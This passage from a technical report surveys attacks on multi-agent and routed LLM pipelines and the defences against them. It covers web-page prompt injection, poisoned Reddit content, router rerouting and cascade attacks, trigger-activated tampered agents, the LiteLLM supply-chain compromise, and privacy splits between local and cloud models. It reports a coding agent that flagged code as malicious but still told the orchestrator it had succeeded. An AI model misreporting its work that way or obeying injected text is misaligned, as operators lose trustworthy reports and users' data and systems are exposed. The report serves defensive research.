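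Web pages of this kind led the systems to run the attacker's code in 45% to 64% of attempts, averaged over the models tested. Ordinary prompt injections worked at most 1% of the time. Pages that contained the whole attack, instead of sending the agent elsewhere for part of it, worked about 20% of the time. In several runs, a coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings next to it, but still reported success to the orchestrator, which then had the code run.

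Triedman and colleagues also tested mixed pairs of GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini in one framework, Crew AI. The attacker wanted the system to either run code or send out the user's data.

| Orchestrator | Sub-agents | Web page: run code | Web page: send data | Local file: run code | Local file: send data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 62% | 27% | 68% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | 30% | 18% | 70% | 65% |
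| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | 17% | 18% | 30% | 23% |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini | 43% | 3% | 48% | 42% |

With the same sub-agents, the attack succeeded more often under the stronger orchestrator in seven of eight comparisons. With GPT-4o as the orchestrator, replacing the strong sub-agents with weak ones made both web attacks succeed less often. The apparent conflict with Wang and Mannby comes from a difference between the attacks. A forged record succeeds as soon as the orchestrator believes it, whereas these attacks required the system to complete several steps, which capable models do better. A weak sub-agent can therefore increase the danger from false information while making a multi-step attack less likely to succeed.

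The agent that acts can also trust a request more because it came through the agent that reads. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, found that 15 of 18 models ran malware after reading a poisoned document, and all 18 did when the request came through another agent. The difference is only three models, and a model counted as vulnerable if one of up to 18 attempts succeeded. The second agent's job was also to execute whatever the first one sent, so its obedience is not very surprising.

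These were mostly attacks on computers through agents that could run programs. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) provides the closest evidence from the web about false information. The researchers tested three systems in which agents search the web from several angles and combine their findings in a report. The attacker can add text to a page that anyone can edit or comment on, such as a Reddit thread. The researchers simulated this by altering search results inside their own software, so no false text reached the public web.

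The study used 176 questions on 11 topics and added about 13 words promoting an invented product, service or business to a single search result. The text reached the agents in 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the system. In those runs, 38% to 51% of the reports mentioned the invented name, or 22% to 37% across all runs. When the agents read whole Reddit threads, the planted text made up less than 4% of what they retrieved, but 30% to 53% of the resulting reports still mentioned the name.

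One report described an invented restaurant in Austin as highly recommended and cited the thread where the recommendation appeared. The citation was accurate, but a reader would not have known that the recommendation came from a single comment. Besides a link, a report to the orchestrator needs to include who made each claim and how many independent sources support it.

Searching widely gave less protection than one might expect because different searches kept returning the same pages. The planted text was also hard to detect because it read more smoothly than ordinary comments. Filters that look for strange wording would have removed the ordinary comments instead. Blocking eight sites with user-written content stopped the attack through those sites and barely changed automatic quality scores, but it removed genuine advice from customers. Zhang and colleagues estimate that using a model to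 screen only the user-written results would increase the number of model calls by 7% to 11%.

This study shows that a short, plausible statement on an ordinary web page can pass through several agents even if it contains no instructions. All three systems ran on GPT-4o mini, so the study can't show whether a stronger orchestrator would have rejected the claims.

### Weak readers or missing checks?

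In *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem is structural. Pipelines, they say, lack boundary verification, meaning explicit checks on what passes from one agent to another, so each agent trusts whatever arrives in the expected place. Such checks would separate web content from instructions, compare the work done with the plan, and confirm which agent sent a message.

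Bappy and colleagues built a pipeline of ten agents and ran it on GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 in turn. Attacks through hostile text in retrieved content succeeded in 61% to 72% of runs, depending on the model. Attacks using fake plans, verdicts and completion signals succeeded in 79% to 86%, and those using impostor agents in 76% to 78%. Once an attack succeeded, the pipeline recovered in at most 22% of runs, even though it included a reviewer, a critic and a validator. The researchers conclude that an attack's success depends on the architecture and hardly at all on the model.

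The test can't answer that question for a mixed pipeline, because all ten agents used the same model in each run. In most of the attacks, the attacker also supplied the plan, verdict or agent directly, so there was no need to deceive a reader. The one attack that depended on misleading a reader varied most between models, by 11 points. The paper's formula for attack success has no term for the model, but this is an assumption rather than an experimental result.

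Wang and Mannby's results contradict the claim in this strong form. Claude Code had the same structure whether Haiku or a model of Opus's tier did the reading, yet the stacked forgery caused 75 errors in one case and none in the other. But their results also support the case for checks, since the aggregators made no errors once they had the source, even with misled workers. The two findings fit together if harm needs both a misled reader and an orchestrator that accepts the report:

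h = m × a

Here h is the share of tasks that end in the attacker's answer, m is the share in which the reader is misled, and a is the share of false reports that the orchestrator accepts. A better reader lowers m and a better check lowers a. With the stacked forgery in Claude Code, m was about 76% and h about 42%, so Opus accepted roughly 55% of the false reports. In the aggregator test, a was 99% without the source and zero with it. (The Claude Code figure is only an average, because the pair and Haiku failed on partly different facts.)

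The choice between remedies therefore depends mostly on cost. Using a better model to read the pages adds cost on every page, while checking adds cost only for the claims that matter. If a shop's agent reads hundreds of pages to support one decision, checking is probably the better choice.

A pipeline's structure can affect its security even when every agent uses the same model. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 100 harmful browser tasks. A single agent completed 10% of them. An orchestrator with four specialists, for navigating, typing, scrolling and clicking, completed 31%, while an orchestrator with one executor completed 3% to 5%. The user was the attacker, so the study measured whether the system refused harmful requests, not whether web pages deceived it. Each specialist saw only a small action that looked harmless,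 much as an orchestrator that receives a short summary sees only a fact that looks harmless.

The least safe agent also doesn't set a firm limit on the safety of the whole system. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that two agents can each be safe on every input and still form an unsafe system when they exchange messages. A system can also be safer than its least safe agent, as the aggregators were when they had the source. Testing each model separately is useful, but developers also have to test the pair.

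### Which position does the most damage

Some studies alter one component at a time to find where an attacker would do the most harm. They test tampering, since the researchers write into a message or replace a model, but they also show how much the rest of the system relies on each component.

*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 mini as a planner and GPT-5 nano as an executor on banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. Hostile text led to a harmful action in 82.0% of attempts when the researchers added it to the planner's first input, 76.1% when they added it to the executor's report, and 60.6% when they added it to the executor's instructions. The 76.1% figure is the closest to the case of a misled sub-agent, but the full risk would be lower because a sub-agent's summary may leave out the hostile text.

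The planner's position looks the most dangerous, but some of that may be due to the choice of models. When Dong and colleagues paired a GPT-5 nano executor with a different model as planner and changed one agent's standing instructions, attacks succeeded 84.4% of the time through the planner and 70.9% through the executor. With Gemini 2.5 Flash in both roles, both rates were about 85%, so GPT-5 nano may be less likely to carry out the attack.

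*Train Locally, Learn Together* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using Qwen3-8B throughout. It replaced one agent with a copy that lacked safety training and measured how often the system complied with 159 harmful requests.

| Layout | Replaced agent | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Three analysers and a synthesiser | None | 19.5% |
| Three analysers and a synthesiser | One analyser | 22.6% to 27.0% |
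| Three analysers and a synthesiser | Synthesiser | 52.8% |
| Chain of four agents | None | 17.6% |
| Chain of four agents | First agent, which drafts the answer | 42.8% |
| Chain of four agents | One later agent | 18.9% to 20.8% |

Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences mean little. The large differences suggest that the agent supplying most of the answer is the most dangerous. Depending on the layout, that agent may be the first or the last.

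*MADBench* (2026), which tests groups of agents that debate a question, found that a compromised orchestrator could easily derail the debate. A compromised sub-agent matters more when the attack can spread to other agents. In a six-agent system described in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), attacks that passed from agent to agent succeeded only 28% of the time but did the most damage when they worked.

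In the parcel example, only the small model reads the help pages, so, like the first agent in the chain, it provides the account that everything after it builds on. If several sub-agents read different pages and the orchestrator compares their reports, one misled sub-agent should do less harm. But the sub-agents have to reach different sources. Zhang and colleagues found that separate searches often lead to the same thread, and two reports based on one forged post would look like confirmation to the orchestrator.

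## Attacks on the component that chooses the model

In a mixed pipeline, a router or the check in a cascade decides which model does the work, and an attacker can try to influence that decision as well as target the orchestrator and its sub-agents. Forcing work up to the large model raises the operator's costs, while keeping it on the small model makes mistakes, and sometimes harmful answers, more likely. In the address change, a seller whose note misleads the small model but not the large one would want the small model to stay in control.

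Researchers have tested these attacks mostly on chat questions and text classification, where the attacker writes part of the question. On a website, the hostile text would have to reach the router through a page.

### Forcing the large model

A typical router gives each question x a difficulty score S(x) and compares it with a threshold τ:

model = large if S(x) ≥ τ, otherwise small

The operator sets the threshold τ so that a chosen share of ordinary questions, such as half, goes to the large model. The attacker adds text that raises a question's score without changing its meaning.

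Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, attacked four open-source routers by adding the same short text to every question. One router compares each question with earlier ones, two are small trained classifiers, and one is a language model that rates how hard the question is. When the researchers tuned the text on the router under attack, 73% to 100% of the questions that would have gone to the small model went to the large one instead. Text tuned on a different router still moved 70% of such questions to the large model on average.

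The text almost never moved a question from the large model to the small one. This happened to no questions when the researchers had tuned the text on the same router, and to 1.2% on average when they had tuned it on another. An attacker can therefore add the text to every question without guessing which ones the router would have sent to the small model.

Users may benefit from the attack. On school mathematics, the share of correct answers rose from 44–50% to 63–67% because the large model was better at it. Users of a flat-price app could run the attack themselves to get the expensive model for less than it costs.

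Shafran and colleagues tested commercial routers in late 2024 and found that the effect of the added text varied between them. On Unify, it moved 79% to 91% of the small model's questions to the large model and multiplied the bill by 1.7. On NotDiamond, it moved only 15% to 21%. On OpenRouter, 9 of the 40 texts sent every question to GPT-4o, at more than eight times the original cost, and the other 31 moved no questions.

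The damage is limited because the worst outcome is that the large model does everything, so an attacker can add more to the bill when the router normally saves more. In the WebArena Verified cascade of AgentTrek-32B and GPT-5.2, forcing every step onto GPT-5.2 would raise the cost per task by about 61%, plus the cost of the small model's wasted calls. If a router normally gave the seven-step address change to GPT-5 mini, forcing it onto Claude Fable 5.2 would raise the cost from about 2 cents to 64 cents.

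### Keeping work on the small model

Attackers find it harder to push questions down to the small model than up to the large one. Shafran and colleagues tuned text to push questions down, and on three of the routers it moved between 9% and 80% of the large model's questions to the small model. On the router that uses a language model, the text moved at most 5% of them down and sent 21% to 55% of the small model's questions up to the large model.

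In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared attacks in both directions on the same four routers, with GPT-4o as the large model and Mixtral-8x7B as the small one. They set each threshold so that half of the questions went to each model. The table gives the share of questions that the attack moved to the model the attacker wanted. "Sees scores" means that the attacker can read the router's score for any text.

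| Router | Maths, up: sees scores | Maths, up: no access | Maths, down: sees scores | Maths, down: no access | Harmful requests, down: sees scores | Harmful requests, down: no access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier | 98.6% | 90.4% | 74.2% | 38.8% | 23.4% | 13.5% |
| Matrix factorization | 99.2% | 62.8% | 94.8% | 77.4% | 92.4% | 62.6% |
| Similarity ranking | 89.6% | 79.4% | 71.4% | 17.8% | 44.8% | 10.2% |
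| Language model | 85.8% | 41.0% | 10.4% | 29.8% | 8.7% | 35.8% |

The "no access" figures probably overstate slightly how well a real outsider would do, because the researchers used the four routers to pick the sample questions on which they based those attacks, and an outsider couldn't do that.

Odd text tends to make a question look harder, which helps explain why the upward attack works better. Zhang and colleagues found that simple questions with the added text produced internal states in the language-model router close to those produced by difficult questions. On two other sets of questions, text meant to keep work on the small model instead reduced that model's share with this router, from 50% to 32.5% on one set and to 42.9% on the other.

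A downward attack can make the system less safe. Mixtral gave a harmful answer to 76% of the harmful requests and GPT-4o to 10.4%. With the matrix factorization router, the system gave harmful answers to 42.8% before any attack on the router and 73.4% afterwards. Compared with using GPT-4o alone, adding the router therefore increased the rate of harmful answers about as much as attacking it did, because the router already sent half of these requests to Mixtral, which seldom refused. The researchers also cite a 2025 report by the security company Adversa AI, which found that a short, ordinary phrase could make GPT-5's router choose a weaker model.

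However, the small model is sometimes the safer choice. When Anthropic's safeguards pass a flagged request to a less capable model, an attacker would want the request to stay with the large one.

### Detecting rerouting text

Zhang and colleagues also built a detector, called RerouteGuard, that checks each question before it reaches the router. It is a small language model trained to classify pairs of questions by whether both, neither or only one contains rerouting text. It pairs each new question with four ordinary ones and blocks it if most of the pairs are classified as having only one question with rerouting text. The check takes about 9 milliseconds.

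The detector caught nearly every attack in the main tests, and the success rate of attacks that push simple questions to the large model fell from about 90% or more to zero. It also wrongly blocked 4% of difficult questions. The test attacks used the same three methods as the training examples, so these results don't show how well the detector would catch attacks that use new methods.

The researchers then let attackers tune their text against the detector as well as the router. Attackers who could see only scores still failed every time, but those with full access to both components succeeded 26% to 32% of the time.

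Simpler defences did worse. When four routers voted, attacks still succeeded at least 99% of the time, because the same text fooled all of them. Filters for unnatural wording caught much of the garbled text but none of the attacks written in ordinary sentences. Shafran and colleagues had found the same weakness in one test, where a filter caught 97% of attacks with 3% false alarms, but none once the attacker made the text read more naturally.

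A web agent would need its own version of such a detector. Shop pages are full of product codes, legal notices and incomplete sentences, unlike the chat questions in these tests, so the false alarm rate could be much higher.

### Attacking the small model and the check together

*When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026) attacks both the small model in a cascade and the check on its answers. The attacker can add a limited amount of text to each question but can't change the models or the rules for switching between them. In the stronger version of the attack, the attacker can also read the small models, the checks and the switching rule, while in the weaker version they can only send questions and observe the answers, delays and costs. The paper simulates the weaker version by tuning the added text on one cascade and trying it, unchanged, on others.

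An attack on only the small model or only the check often fails because the other makes up for it. If the small model gives a wrong answer, the check may reject it and call the large model. If the attack text fools only the check, the small model's answer may still be right. The joint attack tries to make the small model answer wrongly and to control the check's decision. Text aimed at the check can accidentally correct the small model's answer, so the attack favours text that keeps it wrong.

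Sun and colleagues tested 33 cascades built from 12 models on nine datasets covering classification, question answering, writing with required words, mathematics and harmful requests. The attack cut accuracy by up to 84.6% and raised token cost by up to 148.9% and running time by up to 108.9%. These are relative changes, so a fall in accuracy from 78% to 12% would count as 84.6%.

The largest loss of accuracy and the largest rise in cost came from opposite versions of the attack. To cause the most errors, the attacker needs the cascade to stop at the small model's wrong answer, which keeps the cost low, but raising the cost means running the large model, which may correct the answer. The setting p controls this trade-off. It is the share of questions the small model got wrong that the attacker still tries to send to the large model. The table shows the results for one cascade that classifies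 news headlines, with cost in the researchers' own token units.

| Attack | Accuracy | Token cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 13.43 |
| p = 0 | 23.0% | 7.26 |
| p = 0.2 | 41.0% | 14.62 |
| p = 0.6 | 50.0% | 18.34 |
| p = 1 | 63.0% | 22.45 |

A single attack can lower accuracy and raise cost at the same time, but it can't do both by the maximum amount. At p = 0.6, for example, this cascade lost 28 points of accuracy and cost 37% more.

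At p = 0, the cascade got most of its answers wrong and cost 46% less than normal. An operator who watched only the bill would think the cascade was working unusually well. To detect this attack, the operator has to look for unusual drops in escalation too, and check some of the answers that the small model gave alone.

The attack also worked on cascades of commercial models available only through their providers. Text tuned on other systems lowered the accuracy of three such cascades by 15.5 to 19.5 percentage points, but lowered the accuracy of their final models by only 3 to 7.5 points when those models worked alone. Costs fell by 15% to 45% in these tests.

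On the headline cascade at p = 0, three filters for abnormal text raised accuracy from 23% to only 41.5–50%, still below the original 78%. At its strictest setting, one filter stopped 79% of the attacks but also interfered with 45.5% of the harmless questions.

### Where the extra errors come from

A cascade can make more errors than its final model would make alone. Sun and colleagues break down the difference by the stage at which the cascade stops:

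extra error = Σᵢ P(stop at i) × (eᵢ − e_final,ᵢ)

The sum runs over every stage before the last. P(stop at i) is the share of questions that stop at stage i, eᵢ is the error rate of that stage's model on those questions, and e_final,ᵢ is the error rate the final model would have on the same questions. Questions that reach the final model add nothing to the sum, because the final model answers them either way.

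Here is an invented example with one small and one large model.

| Invented numbers | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that stop at the small model | 60% | 80% |
| Small model's error rate on them | 5% | 40% |
| Large model's error rate on the same questions | 3% | 10% |
| Extra error | 0.6 × 0.02 = 1.2 points | 0.8 × 0.30 = 24 points |

Without an attack, the cascade gets 12 more questions wrong per thousand than the large model would. Under attack, it gets 240 more wrong. That number would have been 16 if the attack had only made more questions stop early, and 180 if it had only widened the accuracy gap between the models.

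Something similar seems to have happened in a real test of one two-model cascade. The attack lowered the cascade's accuracy from 78% to 21%, while the large model alone fell only from 76% to 63%. The cascade's extra error relative to the large model went from −2 points to 42. The reported costs suggest that about 61% of questions stopped at the small model before the attack and about 66% during it. That share changed little, but the check was stopping on the wrong questions, and its decisions were right only 18% of the time, down from 86.5%.

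With two models, the extra error is zero if no questions stop at the small model, or if both models are wrong equally often on the questions that stop there. The first case also removes the saving. With more stages, gains at one stage can also cancel losses at another. If the check accepted only correct answers, the extra error would be zero or negative even with a very weak small model, so a better check can protect a cascade as well as a better small model can.

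Sun and colleagues argue that cascades are inherently more error-prone than their final models, even without an attack. This follows only if the final model is at least as accurate on every group of questions that stops early, and more accurate on at least one. They call this assumption mild, but it doesn't hold for the cascade above, which beat its large model by two points before the attack. Most of the other cascades in their transfer tests were slightly worse than their final models, by up to six points. The attacks clearly make cascades much worse, but a cascade that isn't under attack is not necessarily less accurate than its final model.

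### What changes on a website

A seller's note on a web page can't affect a router that chooses a model once, from the user's request alone, but that router can't react to a hostile page either. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, estimated how much harm choosing a model before any hostile text arrives could prevent. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use software tools, even a perfect choice would have reduced harm by at most two percentage points, because some of the models already resisted almost every attack and left little harm to prevent.

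A router that reconsiders its choice of model at each step has to read something that depends on the page, such as the page itself, the small model's internal state, or what the small model writes about its progress. The stuck and milestone monitors read only what the small model writes, so an attack on them is less direct. But a single note on the page that misleads the small model could cause both the wrong action and a confident progress report that keeps the router from calling the large model.

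In the chat tests, the attacker could edit the question, whereas a seller controls a few lines on one page and usually can't see the router's scores or know which models the agent uses. But those lines reach every agent that visits the page. Some site operators already publish text against bots, and a few of them might well try to make visiting agents expensive to run.

A wrong action on a website also persists after the large model takes over, and the error formula doesn't capture this. The formula compares two models on the same question, so for an agent it is exact only for a single step from a given page. Measuring the damage over a whole task requires live runs.

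The studies by Shafran, Zhang, Sun and their colleagues didn't test web agents. Shafran and colleagues leave attacks through third-party content to future work. Sun and colleagues expect the weakness to carry over to agents but don't test this. In *Securing Agentic AI*, a review of open problems, Lotfi and Karim (2026) call the effect of routing decisions on later tool use and delegation "largely unexplored". The chat results are a good reason to test step-level routers on hostile pages, but an operator can't infer from them how often such an attack would succeed.

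A useful test would place the same hostile text on a page in runs with the small model alone, the large model alone and the cascade. It would record which model took each step and whether the task succeeded. If the cascade did worse than the large model mainly on tasks where the small model kept control, the operator would know to fix the check that decides when to escalate. Shafran and colleagues suggest watching for users whose questions reach the large model unusually often. A web agent's operator could similarly watch for websites where escalation is unusually frequent or rare.

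### Choosing among third-party agents

Some orchestrators route work to whole agents rather than models, and outside companies may supply those agents. Many systems choose an agent by reading a description its supplier wrote, so a hostile supplier can write one that manipulates the choice. *Linguistic Firewall* (Alsheich, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) found that such descriptions hijacked a standard router in at least 67.3% of attempts.

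Their alternative ignores descriptions. Before deployment, the operator gives every agent the same trusted test questions and records which ones it answers correctly without using a tool it shouldn't. For a new request, the router calculates

s = W × z

Here z is a list of numbers representing the request's meaning, W holds what the router learned from the test results, and s contains one predicted score per agent. The request goes to the agent with the highest score. The success rate of attacks through descriptions fell to nearly zero because the router never reads the descriptions. Attacks that alter the request remained possible.

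The test questions also help exclude agents that misbehave only when they see a certain trigger, but the researchers included the triggers in those questions. An operator who doesn't know an agent's trigger can't do that, so the agent might well pass.

*Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) studies an attack of this kind that doesn't require changing a model's weights. The attacker tampers with the hidden prompt of one remote agent and places a harmless-looking trigger in the user's request. An orchestrator splits the request among remote agents, and the attack works only if the part with the trigger reaches the tampered agent. In the address change, the trigger might be a voucher code the user copied from a page, and the tampered agent might be an outside service that handles account details.

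The researchers simulated the router with a simple rule. For any part of the request that concerns an account, the chance of reaching the tampered agent is

P = min(1, α + ρ × k)

where k is 1 if the part contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The number α is the router's ordinary tendency to send account work to that agent, and ρ is how much the trigger adds. With invented values of 0.3 for α and 0.5 for ρ, the trigger would raise the chance from 30% to 80%.

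Arif and colleagues tested three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters in three layouts: a hub with agents around it, a chain, and a branching network. When both the trigger and the hidden prompt were present, the attack succeeded in 23% to 33% of runs on average. Tuning their positions and the value of ρ raised this to 60% to 65%. Five guard models, which look for hostile text in individual messages, detected the tuned attack much less often than the original.

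These figures probably overstate the danger to real systems. The attacker supposedly has no control over routing, yet the tuning includes ρ, which sets how strongly the trigger attracts the router. The tests therefore assume that a rerouting attack already works. The researchers also counted a run as successful if the tampered agent produced a marker word, even if it did no harm.

The hidden prompt sometimes activated without its trigger. The rate of these false activations was 20% to 50% in some settings, although Arif and colleagues describe it as close to zero. An operator who tested that agent on ordinary requests would have a fair chance of noticing a problem. An attacker who reduced the false activations would be much harder to catch, since neither the request nor the agent's usual behavior would look suspicious.

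### Compromised gateways and libraries

Many developers send their model calls through a gateway, a program that offers one interface to many providers and often does the routing as well. An attacker who controls the gateway could redirect every request by changing the threshold τ or replacing one model's name with another, without having to fool the router.

According to NHS Digital, someone uploaded two malicious versions of the gateway package LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the main public store for Python software, at 10:39 UTC on March 24, 2026. PyPI blocked them about three hours later. LiteLLM's *Security Update* describes code that searched for cloud credentials, access keys and database passwords, and sent them to a web address made to look like the company's own. The OECD incident entry *Malicious LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromises AI Developer Systems* (2026) attributes the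 attack to a group called TeamPCP.

The attacker seems to have bypassed LiteLLM's normal release process. The company suspected that the break-in began with Trivy, a security scanner in its own build system, according to METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a university notice that repeats the company's summary. The malicious code in version 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded the package. Willison (2026) explains in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing version 1.82.8 was enough to run it. Customers who used the official container image were not affected, because it specified exact versions of the software it relied on.

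LiteLLM's account describes stolen credentials but doesn't mention any change to which model answered a request. The incident is therefore evidence that attackers can get malicious code into a routing component, but not that they have used one to redirect an agent's work. The stolen credentials could still be enough to alter other parts of a pipeline, such as its data stores or prompts.

Checking a package once, before installing it, wouldn't reliably prevent this. Lotfi and Karim describe postmark-mcp, an email tool for agents, which behaved properly for fifteen releases before one added line began copying every outgoing email to an attacker. They add that existing methods for tracking where software comes from don't cover a router's weights, training data or thresholds.

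Customers may not be able to tell which model answered. When Shafran and colleagues tried the commercial router Martian in November 2024, it appeared to ignore their list of models and send every query to the same one. The responses didn't name the model, and the researchers noticed the problem only because the answers were identical whichever models they selected. They treated it as a bug, but a customer would see much the same thing if an attacker had redirected the traffic. An operator can look for such changes by comparing the gateway's log with each provider's usage records, and by regularly sending a few test questions that the large model answers correctly and the small one doesn't.

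## Limiting what each model can see and do

Filtering pages, checking quotations against their sources and guarding the router all make it less likely that hostile text will mislead a model. A designer can also assume that some of it will get through, and limit the data each model receives and the actions it can cause. In the address change, the large model could plan the task without receiving the customer's address, and the model that reads the seller's note could have no way to click anything. Such limits usually make the agent less successful at its tasks, slower or less convenient to use.

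### AgentSymbiotic's privacy mode

The provider of a cloud model receives everything in the model's prompt. When an agent is working on a shop's account page, that includes the customer's address, phone number and past orders. AgentSymbiotic, in which a large and a small model learn from each other's trajectories, has a mode meant to keep such details on the user's computer. Before each step, a local detector scans the content for private information, such as contact details, financial data, health records and passwords. If it finds any, a local Llama model with 8 billion parameters chooses the next action. Otherwise, Claude 3.5 chooses it in the cloud.

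Zhang and colleagues report that this mode completed 50.5% of the WebArena tasks, compared with 52.1% for Claude and 48.5% for Llama. With 812 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the differences could easily be due to chance. The detector flagged 61.2% of cases as private. If Llama had done that share of the tasks and Claude the rest, the expected score would be 49.9%, close to the reported 50.5%.

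Protecting privacy reduced performance only a little here because the distilled Llama was almost as good as Claude on these tasks. A wider gap between the models would increase the loss, since the small model handles most of the task. The mode also needs a fairly powerful computer because the detector has 32 billion parameters, four times as many as the model that acts.

The paper doesn't measure how much private information reached Claude. WebArena has no labels for private data, so the researchers couldn't count what the detector missed. In the one example they publish, the detector correctly flags an account page because it contains an email address and a phone number. But it also concludes that the page has no transaction amounts, although the page lists five orders with their totals. The same mistake on a page that showed only orders could have sent that page to the cloud. The detector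 is also instructed not to treat full names as private.

### Private pages in the history

Even a perfect detector might not keep private pages from Claude, the large model. Claude chooses each action from the whole interaction history, while the small model uses only the current page. The paper doesn't describe removing earlier private pages from the history before Claude receives it.

Suppose the user asks the agent to send her latest order to the work address saved in her account. The account page contains her home and work addresses, so Llama handles that step. The order form rejects the postcode, and the agent opens a help page about postcode formats. The help page contains nothing private, so Claude handles that step, but the history in its prompt includes the account page. Unless the program removes flagged pages from the history, a private page stays private only if every later step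 also runs locally.

The store of past trajectories could leak information in a similar way, because the examples that the large model retrieves from it can include pages that the detector would have kept local. The developer would have to remove private details before saving a trajectory as well as before sending the current one.

The *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) describes a related rule for agents that operate graphical interfaces. A local model does the work and monitors its own progress, and the system calls a cloud model only if the task has gone off course and the current context contains no sensitive data. The two models share a record of the trajectory, so the protection depends on whether the check for sensitive data covers the whole record or just the latest screen.

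### Local and cloud agents that measured leakage

The survey by Wang and colleagues distinguishes two ways to divide work involving private data between a local model and a cloud model. The local model can remove personal details from a request before passing it on, or it can keep all the private data and use the cloud model only for general help. Later studies measured what reached the cloud under similar arrangements.

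*AgBench* (Han and Saikumar, 2026) compared four arrangements on 60 tasks involving files, information retrieval and command-line work. It identified 527 sensitive items in the task instructions and files, such as credentials and personal records, and counted how many appeared in the cloud model's input. The local model was Qwen3.8-27B and the cloud model was DeepSeek V4 Flash. The table gives the results for one of the two computers tested, running one task at a time. The times are averages over the 29 tasks that all four arrangements completed.

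| Arrangement | Tasks completed (of 60) | Sensitive items sent to the cloud | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local model only | 35 | 0% | 7.0 |
| Cloud model only | 50 | 76% | 2.1 |
| Cloud model leads and delegates | 39 | 71% | 15.8 |
| Local model leads and asks for help | 44 | 22% | 6.8 |

Having the cloud model delegate to a local model barely improved privacy, because the cloud model still received task files and the local model's reports. When the local model led, it could finish some tasks without contacting the cloud. On the second computer, the cloud-led arrangement exposed 67% of the items and the local-led arrangement exposed 13%. Repeated runs differed by up to six completed tasks, so the difference between 39 and 44 completed tasks may be due to chance, but the difference in exposure is much larger.

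On the computer in the table, the total cloud bill was higher with the local model in charge than with the cloud model alone. The cloud model received less text, but more of it was new text that the provider billed at the full input price, and the cloud model also wrote more. When Han and Saikumar ran eight tasks at once with the local model in charge, exposure fell to 2% or less, but many of those tasks failed, some before any sensitive information could reach the cloud.

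These tasks didn't involve clicking through websites. A web agent has less control over what it receives, because a page shows private and ordinary information together. But the main result probably applies to web agents too, since a cloud model directing a web task also needs reports on what the pages contain.

*PAAC* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) lets the cloud model direct the task but replaces private values with labelled placeholders. A local model proposes which words are sensitive, and ordinary code makes the substitutions. In the address change, the cloud model might write an action to type DELIVERY_ADDRESS into the street field. The code puts in the real address on the user's device just before the action runs. The local model then summarises the result, and the code replaces any private values in the summary before sending it to the cloud model. The cloud model's history therefore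 contains placeholders too, which closes the gap in AgentSymbiotic's mode for every value that the local model recognises.

On three agent benchmarks, this reduced leakage by a factor of two to six compared with earlier systems that combine local and cloud models, and raised average accuracy by 15% to 36%. The leakage score counts only exact copies of the values that the user's privacy settings cover, so it leaves out what the labels reveal, such as the fact that the user has a bank balance. If the local model fails to recognise a private value, the cloud model receives it unchanged.

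An agent can also send the cloud model private details that the current task doesn't need. In *PrivScope*, Seeam, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that keep a user profile and a history of earlier tasks. An agent looking for a dentist might include the user's exact address, insurance number and calendar in its request, although the cloud model needs only the area and the type of care. PrivScope keeps exact identifiers on the device, drops details that the subtask doesn't need and makes others less specific. The local model then uses the exact details to choose among the results.

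In 100 medical-booking tasks, 17.7% of the profile information leaked without PrivScope and none leaked with it. A simulated attacker's success at re-identifying users fell from 64.3% to 23.1%, so the remaining details could still identify some people when combined. With two of the three cloud models, task success stayed close to its level without PrivScope.

*CORE* (2025) applies the same idea to phone screens. A local model ranks blocks of the screen by relevance, and the cloud model chooses an element from the best block. This reduced the screen content sent to the cloud by up to 55.6%, but task success was slightly lower than with a cloud model that received everything. Like a page filter, the ranking could leave out the button the agent needs.

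These measurements cover what a curious cloud provider could learn, but not how well private data is protected from a hostile website. A seller's note could still cause a local model to type the customer's phone number into a public review, even if no cloud model received the number. To prevent that, the designer has to limit what the local model can do.

### Separating reading from acting

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing an assistant between two models. He was concerned that an assistant able to read email and act on the user's behalf might follow a stranger's emailed instructions to delete the user's other messages. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which is left to a quarantined model that has no tools. This report calls them the planner and the reader.

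*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) applies this and other restricted designs to ten kinds of agent. The paper argues, in a passage quoted in Conffab's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees as long as the agents and their defences rely on current language models. Developers who want reliable protection therefore have to give up some of the agent's capabilities.

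CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, develops the two-model pattern into a full system. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the planner turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes all the tool calls. When the program needs information from an untrusted source, the interpreter gets it from the reader and stores it in a variable.

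A simplified plan for the address change might look like this:

```
open(shop + "/account")
click(find("link to the list of orders"))
click(find("link to the newest order"))
if check("the page has a button for changing the delivery address"):
    click(find("the button for changing the delivery address"))
    type(find("street field"), street)
    type(find("postcode field"), postcode)
    click(find("save button"))
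else:
    ask_user()
```

The planner writes all of this before the agent opens the shop. The street and postcode come from the user's request. For each `find`, the reader returns a position on the page, and for each `check`, it answers yes or no.

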